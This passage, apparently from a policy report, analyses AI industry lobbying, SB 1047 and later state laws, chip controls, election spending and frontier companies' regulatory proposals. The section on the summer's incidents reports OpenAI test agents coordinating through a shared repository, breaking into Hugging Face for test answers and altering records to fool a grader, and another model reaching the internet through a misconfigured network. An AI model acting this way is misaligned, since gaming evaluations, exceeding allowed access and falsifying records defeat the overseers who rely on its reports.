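| Anthropic | Test openly released models; restrict exports of certain weights | Keep the AI Safety Institute; require tests if evidence shows critical risks | – | Control the H20, review smaller orders, fund enforcement |
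| Google | – | Voluntary, by a developer's home government, with results accepted abroad | Preempt laws on frontier models | "Balanced" controls, with less burden on cloud providers |
| Meta | Support | – | – | None on open models |
| Microsoft | – | – | – | More countries in the first tier; stronger enforcement for trusted data centres |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Support | Regulate harmful uses, not the development of models | Federal lead; states police harmful conduct | – |
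| Center for AI Policy | – | Define frontier AI; make developers respond to simulated emergencies | – | – |
| CSET | Support | Work with laboratories on security threats; protect whistleblowers | – | – |
| CNAS | Keep America at the frontier of open models | Work with laboratories on security threats | – | Agreements with other governments to stop smuggling |
| The plan | Encourage, and leave release decisions to developers | Federal evaluations, but no mandatory tests | Consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funds | Stronger enforcement; promote exports to allies |

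Meta and Andreessen Horowitz got the support they wanted for open models. Officials also proposed a better financial market for computing power, which Semafor compares to commodity markets, where traders buy goods for immediate or later delivery. Such a market could help smaller developers, who find it hard to rent large numbers of chips without a long contract.

Supporters of frontier testing got less of what they asked for from the plan. Anthropic welcomed its approach to safety testing and said many of the recommendations reflected Anthropic's own submission, but still wanted strict export controls and transparency standards. The plan left out the mandatory emergency exercises that the Center for AI Policy had proposed.

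The plan's clause on state laws was weaker than the preemption OpenAI and Google had asked for. Only Congress could enact that preemption, and the Senate had voted down a moratorium on such laws three weeks earlier. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that the plan was only advisory, although Trump issued three binding executive orders alongside it, including one to promote exports of American AI.

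### What a match shows

Many of these requests matched views the administration already held. Trump had ordered the plan on 23 January 2025 to sustain and enhance American dominance in AI. Vice President Vance said in Paris the next month that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. OpenAI began its submission by quoting Trump's order, and Google quoted Vance on the first page of its own. The companies knew what officials wanted to hear, so the plan's lack of mandatory tests is weak evidence that either company changed anyone's mind.

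Anthropic also adapted to its audience by presenting AI risks as a matter of national security, which Platformer compared to a dog owner hiding a pill in peanut butter. Anthropic is right that the plan reflects its requests, but other respondents had also asked for faster permits and federal testing. When dozens of organisations make the same request, it is impossible to tell from the plan alone which of them influenced it.

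Private contact makes the influence of consultation comments even harder to trace. A co-author of the comment from Ai2, a non-profit that develops open models, writes in Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research* that he had also discussed the state of AI privately with White House staff. If Ai2 had any influence on the plan, it might have come from those conversations.

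IAPP compared the plan with the comments of 755 organisations and tried to separate their ideas from the administration's own. It found that the plan matched the comments on worker training, energy and cooperation with industry, among other things. It treated the clause on state laws as mainly the administration's idea, but OpenAI, Google and the Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, had all asked for preemption of state laws. The clause may reflect both the administration's own views and these requests, and a comparison of texts cannot separate the two.

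Copyright is evidence that the companies did not simply write the plan. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz all wanted the government to protect training on copyrighted works, and Trump expressed sympathy for this when he announced the plan. Thousands of individuals and more than 400 Hollywood figures opposed it. The White House left copyright out of the plan. This disappointed everyone who had asked for a clear rule, but it suited the companies better than a rule against them would have, because they could keep training while the courts decided.

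A match between the comments and the plan would be better evidence of influence if officials had reversed an earlier position after reading the comments, or adopted an unusual detail that only one respondent had suggested. The plan's main features do not clearly meet either condition. The plan also left out privacy legislation and guardrails for high-risk uses, which organisations commonly requested.

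### Chip sales after the plan

The plan was a poor guide to what the government would do about chips. In April 2025 the administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20, as Anthropic had wanted. In May it announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule, weeks after Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) had argued for strengthening the controls. In July, about a week before publishing the plan, which promised stronger enforcement, it agreed to let Nvidia resume H20 sales. Winston & Strawn, a law firm, describes a deal under which two chip designers got licences to sell to China in exchange for 15 per cent of the revenue.

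In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Huang, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent. At the speed assumed earlier, Tencent's chips could perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in several American laws, in under three weeks.

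None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia later said that it had halted H200 shipments to China. The approvals therefore cannot explain the Chinese models that appeared in early 2026, and they provide no evidence about Huang's argument that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia. Chinese progress during the controls is only weak evidence that they do not work, because the overseas loophole stayed open until the Commerce Department's interim rule of 16 November.

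Anthropic had put its requests in a public document, but Huang made his case directly to President Trump. Huang and Trump stayed close. Huang resigned in November 2026 amid a scandal involving a former executive of Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied the directors.

By then, members of both parties in Congress were using fear of China to argue for more regulation. They wanted to add chip controls to the annual defence bill. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. The Republican Speaker and the Democratic leader in the House both supported adding restrictions. Before Huang was due to testify in December, Nvidia announced that some overseas cloud providers would have to verify the location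 of its chips. Respondents to the White House had suggested such checks in spring 2025.

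## The burden on small companies and the case for one federal law

In 2025 OpenAI and Google asked the White House to displace state laws on frontier models. Venture investors had already made one of the most popular arguments for this, that safety laws hurt start-ups most. Lawyers, testers and auditors cost about the same whether a company has 50 employees or 50,000, so a small company pays a much larger share of its income to comply. On this view, safety laws protect big companies from smaller competitors, and 50 different state laws would multiply the harm to start-ups.

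A fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue than of a large one's. The Commerce Department estimated that its 2024 reporting rule would take each developer about 333 hours a year, or $100,000 at $300 an hour. If a full safety law cost ten times as much, it would consume 20 per cent of revenue at a start-up with $5 million, 0.2 per cent at a company with $500 million and 0.005 per cent at one with $20 billion. But the start-up would pay nothing if the law exempted it. In the biggest dispute of this kind, over California's SB 1047 in 2024, the two sides disagreed about whom the bill covered.

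### Which companies SB 1047 covered

The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) put most of its duties on the "developer" of a very large model, meaning a company that spent more than $100 million on compute to train one or more than $10 million to fine-tune one.

Before training, a developer had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan that included tests. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as a biological weapon that caused mass casualties or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage to infrastructure. It could not release the model if the risk of such harm was unreasonable. It also had to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

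Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, answered the complaint about start-ups by saying that these spending limits would exempt most of the smaller ones, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024). The blogger TheZvi, who supported the bill and read all of it, came to the same conclusion in *Guide to SB 1047*.

Besides disputing the thresholds, a16z told Wiener that the law would cover anyone who modified a covered model in any way, because the bill set no minimum cost for "covered model derivatives", meaning copies and modified versions. This argument confused the models the bill mentioned with the companies it regulated. The definition of a derivative determined which versions of a model the original developer had to consider. In the final bill, a start-up that spent less than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model was not a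 developer and did not have to write a safety plan.

Opponents also made contradictory predictions about which companies the thresholds would cover. Andreessen Horowitz expected them to cover a large number of start-ups soon. R Street Institute's *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047* objected that computing costs were falling so fast that a competitor could train a model six months later and escape regulation. If the coalition was right, the bill had a gap, but it would also have burdened fewer small companies over time.

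### Start-ups that build on someone else's model

A start-up with no duties of its own could still have suffered if the bill changed how its suppliers behaved. The bill gave it some protection by voiding any clause in a developer's terms of service that shifted liability under the bill onto customers.

Open-weight models were a more serious problem because the developer also had to take reasonable care that derivatives of its model did not pose unreasonable risks, including versions that strangers had made after downloading the weights. Start-ups feared that Meta would stop publishing its models to avoid this liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Human-Centered AI institute, called the bill "troubling" because it might concentrate the technology in a few large companies. Her institute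 receives money from Google and IBM, and Andreessen Horowitz had invested in a start-up she founded.

The bill limited this liability by excluding harms where the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, which resembles the marginal-risk test that NTIA adopted the same summer. But in 2024 no developer could prove that nobody would ever fine-tune its model into something dangerous. A cautious legal department might well have advised against publishing the weights of a $100 million model. Start-ups would then have lost a free model to build on, even though the bill did not apply to them. This was the best version of the Little Tech argument, and it depended on Meta's reaction rather than the start-ups' own compliance costs.

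Andreessen Horowitz also warned that start-ups could suddenly lose access to a model if the state ordered its developer to shut it down. Customers can also suddenly lose access without a state law, as Anthropic's did in June 2026.

### Claims about prison and the "kill switch"

Y Combinator organised a letter signed by over 140 companies, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. The signatories claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", as quoted in Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. The journalist Lovely called this "flatly untrue" in *Lies and deception*.

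Lovely was right. An earlier version of the bill, which Plural Policy reproduces, required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Perjury means wilfully swearing to something false, so a developer who merely failed to foresee a misuse would not have committed it. The lawyers at Andreessen Horowitz conceded that perjury required wilfulness, but argued more narrowly that an officer would have to swear to the "nature and magnitude" of harms that nobody could measure, and might fear prosecution for leaving one out.

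They added that start-ups would hire lawyers to list every conceivable risk, which would make the certificates less informative. They cited a study of financial reporting in which analysts made worse decisions when companies disclosed too much. This is a good point about any law that makes companies describe their own risks, and it applies at least as much to large companies as to small ones.

Andreessen Horowitz also disputed Wiener's statement that the duty to shut a model down applied only to models within the developer's control. It read the July text as applying the duty to every covered model, which a developer could not obey after releasing the weights. The final definition covers only training and the models and derivatives that a developer controls, so an open developer would not have had to recall released weights. The firm's other objection was that every developer would need a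 "kill switch", since nobody could know before training whether a model would be covered. But developers can estimate a model's training compute, and the market price of that compute, before they start.

Wiener and the firm also disagreed about civil liability. Wiener maintained that existing law already allowed much broader claims against developers. The firm answered that software contracts usually prevent customers from suing for negligence over purely financial losses. That is true of many customers, but the bill dealt with mass casualties and wrecked infrastructure, and most victims would have had no contract with the developer. The bill's penalties were new, however. A developer that had spent $100 million on compute could have paid up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, on top of damages.

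Some of the opposition was coordinated. Andreessen Horowitz set up a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives. The National Venture Capital Association warned in its *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) that California had a budget deficit and relied on capital gains taxes, so even a slight migration of AI start-ups could reduce its revenue. An earlier attack on the bill, quoted in June in Geek News Central's *Little Tech Brings a Big Flex to Sacramento* (2024), contains almost the same sentence.

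### Anthropic's requests and the August amendments

The large developers mostly opposed the bill too. According to XM's *Anthropic says California AI bill's benefits likely outweigh costs*, Meta said it would make the state unfavourable to AI development, and OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI instead. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal efforts. The second objection became weaker five months later, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind much of the federal work.

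In July 2024 Anthropic told legislators that it would support the bill only if they made substantial changes. It wanted the state to concentrate on companies that caused a catastrophe and do much less to police companies' precautions beforehand. Under its proposal, a court would consider the quality of a company's safety plan when deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care. Anthropic also asked legislators to drop the proposed regulator and the duty on cloud providers to identify large customers. Anthropic already had a detailed safety policy, so a law that gave weight to such policies would have suited it.

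Legislators amended the bill in August. The table compares the final bill with the text that its critics had attacked.

| Subject | Earlier text | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's declaration | Certification under penalty of perjury | Signed statement of compliance |
| Standard for the safety plan | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | Reasonable care |
| State body | Frontier Model Division | Board of Frontier Models, with nine members, one from the open-source community |
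| Outside audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |
| Shutdown | All covered models, on Andreessen Horowitz's reading | Only models that the developer controls |
| Fine-tuning | No minimum cost | More than $10 million |

A developer now faced civil penalties for a safety failure only if the failure caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety, though the attorney general could still ask a court for an order before then. The quality of a developer's safety plan became relevant to whether it had taken reasonable care, as Anthropic had asked. But the duty on cloud providers remained, and the audit requirement would start two years sooner. Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August that the amended bill was "halfway" between the version it had suggested and the original. It now believed the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain.

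The amendments removed the basis for the claims about prison and for much of the dispute over shutdowns. They did little to address the lack of accepted safety tests, which Andreessen Horowitz had also raised. House Science Committee Democrats also told California's leaders that the standards and evaluations the bill relied on were "significantly underdeveloped". Their senior member, Zoe Lofgren, represents part of Silicon Valley, but academics with no stake in the bill had made similar points to the House of Lords.

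### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He said this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous. He also said the bill took no account of whether a company used a model in a high-risk setting, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He did not mention start-ups or compliance costs.

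The objection about small models supports covering more companies, including some start-ups, which is nearly the opposite of what the venture investors wanted. The objection about basic functions is weaker, because a developer had to test a model for critical harms but did not have to repeat the tests for every recipe or email it wrote. TheZvi replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the required safeguards mostly meant having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it.

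Newsom rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe. He wanted any law to follow from "empirical evidence and science". But the test results and incident reports that the bill required would have been some of the best evidence. Wiener said the veto left developers with "no binding restrictions" from American policymakers, Legal Dive reported.

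The Little Tech argument may have influenced Newsom, although he did not adopt it in public. He had heard it from many companies that California partly depends on for tax revenue, and he mentioned the danger of curtailing innovation.

### What estimates of compliance cost rest on

Andreessen Horowitz said in its letter to Wiener that the certification rules would "substantially increase" costs, but it did not estimate them. As evidence that even well-funded start-ups have little money left for lawyers after paying for compute, it cited an article about why OpenAI might lose $5 billion that year, though few people would consider OpenAI part of Little Tech.

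Estimates of compliance costs depend heavily on their assumptions. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation calculated that a small European business deploying a high-risk AI system might pay up to €400,000 to comply with the draft AI Act. Most of this was the cost of setting up a quality-management system from scratch, which the center took from a study for the European Commission. Some of the study's researchers objected that many companies already had such a system. The estimate was also for uses such as hiring software, so it is almost no help in working out the cost of testing a frontier model.

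The Commerce Department's estimate of 333 hours covered only reporting. Andreessen Horowitz has itself asked for federal studies of what rules cost start-ups, which implies that the evidence is limited.

To show that a law entrenches large companies, one would have to estimate the cost of compliance and compare it with a new competitor's other costs. A developer covered by SB 1047 was spending at least $100 million on compute for one model. A compliance cost of $1 million would have added at most 1 per cent to that spending, and even $10 million would have been a smaller obstacle than the cost of compute.

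### From SB 1047 to the laws that passed

Newsom appointed a group of academics, including Li, to study frontier models. The group published a draft in March 2025, took public comments, including LawAI's defence of numerical thresholds, and finished its report in June. It favoured transparency, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. It was wary of basing a rule on a developer's size, since a small company can build a powerful model.

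Wiener's next bill, SB 53, adopted much of the group's advice on transparency but still gave its heaviest duties only to developers with revenue above $500 million. It has no general duty to shut a model down and requires no outside audit. According to the California State Assembly, late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, exempted misleading statements made in good faith, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty is about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

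Industry groups still opposed SB 53, but Anthropic supported it. OpenAI asked Newsom in August 2025 to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government, which would have addressed the overlap between laws without a veto. After Newsom signed the law, Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, Collin McCune, credited it with provisions that took account of start-ups, but still objected that it regulated how companies develop the technology.

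McCune's response shows how opponents' arguments changed once a law exempted nearly every start-up. They could no longer rely on the cost of compliance, so they argued more that states should regulate harmful uses and that many states might pass such laws.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, after amendments that brought it close to SB 53 and cut its maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois' SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, and Connecticut has a narrower law on internal reporting and whistleblowers, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. Tam says companies that merely use frontier models should also check whether their contracts with developers contain new safety and reporting obligations. A start-up below every law's threshold may therefore still need a few hours of legal advice.

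### Whether many state laws multiply the cost

The cost of a patchwork of state laws depends on how much the laws differ. Suppose the first law costs a developer $1 million a year and each further law adds $100,000, because the developer can send every state nearly the same documents. Four laws would then cost $1.3 million a year, and 50 would cost $5.9 million. If each state required completely different work, the totals would be $4 million and $50 million.

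The frontier laws resemble each other, especially those of California and New York, so the lower figures are probably closer to the truth so far. Illinois' audit requirement is an exception, though a developer could presumably show one audit to several states. The full duties fall on companies with large revenues, so a start-up exempt from fifty such laws would have to do little more than confirm that it is exempt.

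Start-ups have more reason to complain about other state AI laws, such as Colorado's rules on automated decisions about jobs and loans, because these can apply to a small company that has never trained a large model. Advocates of preemption (a federal law overriding state laws on the same matter) often discuss both kinds of law together, but the burden that laws like Colorado's place on start-ups is a poor reason to abolish laws like California's.

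A single federal law would have advantages. Companies would have one set of reports to file, and federal officials have access to classified information about weapons that state officials lack. But the case for replacing state laws depends on having a federal law to replace them, and in 2025 Congress considered removing the state laws before passing one.

### The moratorium and the executive order

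In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senators turned the ban into a condition for receiving federal broadband money, and then tried to negotiate a five-year version. Attorneys general of both parties objected, partly because the ban threatened state laws on child safety and fraud. Amodei said a ten-year ban was too blunt when AI was changing so quickly. After the compromise collapsed, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

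On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that he considered burdensome. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list them. States on the list could lose some of their broadband money. He also called for a proposal for a federal law, with exceptions for child safety and other subjects.

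An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so much of its effect depends on the lawsuits. One ground Trump gave for them was that state laws unconstitutionally regulate trade between states. Andreessen Horowitz had made that argument against SB 1047 in 2024, citing a Supreme Court case about the treatment of pigs. California won that case, but most justices agreed that a state law may not burden interstate trade far more than it benefits the state. The argument is old and many lawyers know it, so its appearance in the order does not show that officials took it from the firm.

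### Spending on the elections of 2026

Preemption was also a main dispute between the AI industry's political committees in the November 2026 congressional elections, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. These committees are super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums to support or oppose candidates but may not coordinate with them. One of them, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with money from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. Its strategist Zac Moffatt told Fox News that it supported candidates who understood the need for a national framework.

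Public First, which wants stricter rules, formed months later to oppose it. Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated non-profit on condition that it not spend the money on elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Such a condition is less restrictive than it sounds, because a group that receives money for its other work can spend more of its remaining funds on candidates.

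The figures for the two networks come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and Meta's from The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*.

| Group | Money | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million spent | 41 of 48 congressional candidates elected, with two races still uncalled |
| Public First | More than $63 million spent, by its own count | 10 of 17 congressional candidates elected |
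| Meta's committees | $65 million received from Meta, of which they refunded $25 million | No overall count; backed candidates of both parties, mainly in state races |

The side that wanted more regulation therefore spent more than its main rival, although Meta's net $40 million would reverse that if the committees spent it all. These totals also omit some money. Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, NOTUS reported, but their filings showed only $50.8 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Part of the gap may be money held by Leading the Future's non-profit, Build American AI, which campaigns against stricter regulation and does not have to name its donors, according to Citation Needed.

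The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million for him. Bores lost in June. According to Fortune (2026), it was the only race up to then that both networks had contested. His defeat left the RAISE Act in place, and it cost Leading the Future a planned second donation of $25 million, which Brockman withdrew after protests from OpenAI's employees.

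Leading the Future's 41 wins overstate its influence, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. Sledge found in late October that AI committees had put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. In November, they often lost the contested races they did enter. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans backed by AI committees were defeated, probably meaning those in contested races. The largest bet was on Darline Graham, who lost a Senate race in South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler).

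Wiener won a seat in the House with Public First's help. His win is weak evidence of the power of money, because Democrats did well nearly everywhere and two-thirds of voters in an exit poll said AI would do more harm than good.

### Evidence and election money

The letters about SB 1047 contained claims that critics could and did check against the text of the bill. Legislators fixed some real faults and ignored some unfounded objections. Election advertising gives officials much less useful information. The Texas Tribune (2026) found AI committees running adverts that did not mention AI, so legislators could not learn from them what a safety audit costs a company with 50 employees.

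Political spending can still affect a law even when it provides no information about that law. Legislators may avoid a subject if they fear that a rich committee will oppose them, and donors may get meetings more easily. But candidates do not always back the positions of the committees that support them. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on adverts for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and supported state AI rules that the group's donors opposed.

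After the elections, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats will have 56 seats. Preemption generally needs 60 votes too, and state laws remain in force while Congress debates it. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, one of the federal bills, so that it would displace only state laws less strict than its own rules. Developers would then have a national minimum but would still have to comply with stricter state laws.

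## When leading AI companies ask for regulation

The AI industry is less hostile to regulation than the fight over state laws suggests. By late 2026, several of the largest developers were publicly asking for more regulation. Anthropic had drafted a bill, Google had designed a regulator, and OpenAI wanted limits on how far AI systems may surpass people. Some investors and smaller developers answered that these companies wanted rules that would shut out their rivals.

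### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually acquire their own regulation and that it mainly benefits them. A rule that raises prices slightly costs each customer too little to be worth fighting but may be worth millions to each producer. Stigler listed four things an industry may want from the state: subsidies, control over who enters the market, measures against substitute products, and fixed prices.

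Each has a rough counterpart in AI. Cheap public computing is a subsidy, and a licence to train large models controls entry to the market. Limits on open-weight models restrict a substitute for paid closed models. If laboratories agree to slow development, they restrict what they compete to offer, much as a cartel restricts output.

Lobbying is an attempt to influence officials, and it can produce a good rule. In *Examining Regulatory Capture in AI Governance*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy and reserved the word "capture" for industry influence that harms the public interest. Anyone who alleges capture therefore has to show both the influence and the harm. Providing expertise differs from both lobbying and capture, because officials need information that only developers can give them. However, the Lords committee warned that relying on too few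 experts can itself lead to capture.

In 1983 another economist, Bruce Yandle, explained how firms can profit from other people's moral campaigns. Baptists in the American South wanted a law against selling alcohol on Sundays because they disapproved of drinking. Bootleggers, who sold it illegally, wanted the same law because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The two groups did not have to cooperate, and the Baptists were sincere. The law may also have reduced drinking, so the bootleggers' support does not prove it was bad.

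It is more useful to look for details that only the bootleggers, the businesses that profit from a rule, need. In the late 1970s American regulators in effect made new coal power stations install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur western coal. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air, but only the producers of dirtier eastern coal needed the rule to cover power stations that burned cleaner coal.

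### What five companies asked for

The table compares the companies' main proposals. The entries for OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft come from Pielemeier and colleagues, and Microsoft's position dates from 2023.

| Proposal | Who may block a release | Who audits | Who is covered | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework, June | A government agency, directly or through the courts | Independent evaluators, possibly with licences | Developers above 10^25 operations that also pass a revenue or spending test | Override only if federal law is at least as strict as the framework, and only on the same functions |
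| Anthropic's draft bill, November | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Evaluators on a Commerce Department register | The largest developers | Override some laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports |
| Amodei's principles, 30 November | A public authority, which could also halt training and internal use | The government or approved third parties, plus evaluators inside the company | Companies at or near the frontier | Federal minimum; states may go further in many areas |
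| OpenAI | Not stated | Independent auditors, with a federal testing centre | – | States legislate first, as a bridge to a national standard |
| Google | Nobody at its discretion; developers certify their own compliance | Established audit firms | Developers above 10^26 operations, until a capability test is ready | Federal lead on national security |
| Microsoft (2023) | A licensing body | Testers, as part of licensing | Models, and data centres used for training | – |
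| Meta | Nobody | No external audits mentioned | – | – |

Anthropic's framework offered legislators a range of options, from an agency that could prohibit a release to one that would have to sue to stop one. The draft bill takes the narrowest option. Baker Botts explains that a judge could halt a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would be the only federal agency that could act.

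Anthropic had a private reason to want such limits. On 12 June, one day after Amodei published his policy essay, the Commerce Department sent the letter that made Anthropic switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). But the framework published alongside the essay already included the option of going through the courts, so Anthropic did not invent that safeguard in response to the letter.

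Amodei asked for much more on 30 November. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), he wanted developers to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next generation. This is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement. He also called federal law a minimum that states could exceed in many areas, which is hard to reconcile with a draft bill that would override some of their laws. Legislators who like the principles may want to check whether Anthropic has changed the draft to match.

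Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) comes closest to what Stigler described. It proposes a frontier AI regulatory organisation (FARO) that the industry would fund and a federal agency would supervise. Industry representatives would share the board with independent directors. Auditors would at first check only whether a company had followed its own safety framework, using a predefined set of documents. The company could respond to problems before the auditors finalised their report and sent it to FARO in confidence. Walker (2026) calls the audits "voluntary" in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*.

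A serious argument for this design is that government agencies struggle to hire people who understand frontier models, while a body outside the civil service could pay market salaries. Google cites the organisations that regulate American stockbrokers and electricity networks. These organisations set rules that bind their members but that the government can veto. Google also cites the American Medical Association, which is a less reassuring example because it lobbies for doctors, while state boards license them.

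Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that Google is also trying to decide which harms deserve special attention. Google's plan would create a new regulator for threats to national security and leave most everyday uses of AI to existing law. The objection is partly fair, though Google also asked for new federal rules on children's use of chatbots.

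Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejected review before release. He offered to give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training, and warned that delaying a release "even by a month" could cost the United States its lead. A one-month delay would shorten a lead of four to seven months but not end it. Early access would give officials more time to study a model, but they could do little with their findings without the power to stop its release.

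Microsoft's 2023 licensing plan would have given the government the most direct control over who could enter the market. It would have required licences for data centres as well as models, and Microsoft owns many data centres. The company helped lead the July 2026 letter against premature restrictions on open weights, so it may have changed its position since 2023.

### How the summer's incidents changed the requests

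Anthropic began asking for binding tests in June, before the summer's incidents. Until then it had mostly supported transparency laws. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Amodei justified the change by saying that Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability had shown that frontier models posed real risks to banks and infrastructure.

In July OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased model could exploit software flaws. Its agents started communicating through a software repository that their test environments shared, and then broke into Hugging Face, apparently to look for answers to the test. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that they also altered records of their actions in order to fool the automated grader. In September another internal OpenAI model got limited internet access through a badly configured network.

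A power to block releases would not have stopped the July attack, because OpenAI had not released the model. It is unclear whether Anthropic's June framework would have required OpenAI to report the attack. The framework's definition of a critical incident covers the theft of a model's weights and a loss of control that injures someone, and neither had happened. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, but only if the deception demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

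The later proposals fit the incidents much better. In September Amodei asked for independent evaluators to work permanently inside each laboratory. NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026) says he compared this to bank supervision. In November he also asked for public disclosure of serious incidents and for risk assessments before a company trains a new frontier model or uses it internally.

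OpenAI's requests changed too, though less clearly. *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI* (Das, 2025) reported that the company wanted frontier laboratories to agree on shared safety principles and reporting methods. A year later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards.

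They wanted to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses some improvements in reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code. The post also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

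Campaigners used the same incidents to ask for more. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a letter that it and 19 other organisations sent to Senate leaders on 16 September. They wanted the government, "not AI companies", to set binding safety standards. They also asked for mandatory independent audits and a federal law that would let states set stricter rules.

The incidents are good evidence that developers cannot reliably contain their own agents and that an unreleased model can harm another company. They support mandatory checks before internal use. They are much weaker evidence for the letter's statement that advanced AI clearly poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". OpenAI was deliberately testing the model's hacking skills, and the attack did far less damage than the threshold in Anthropic's draft bill. But a near miss can reveal a risk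 before anyone suffers serious harm, and the bill is worded to cover foreseeable risks too.

### Cohere's objection

The day after Amodei's September essay, the Canadian developer Cohere published *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, a reply by its chief executive, Aidan Gomez. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but accuses a few dominant companies of seeking permission to form a cartel.

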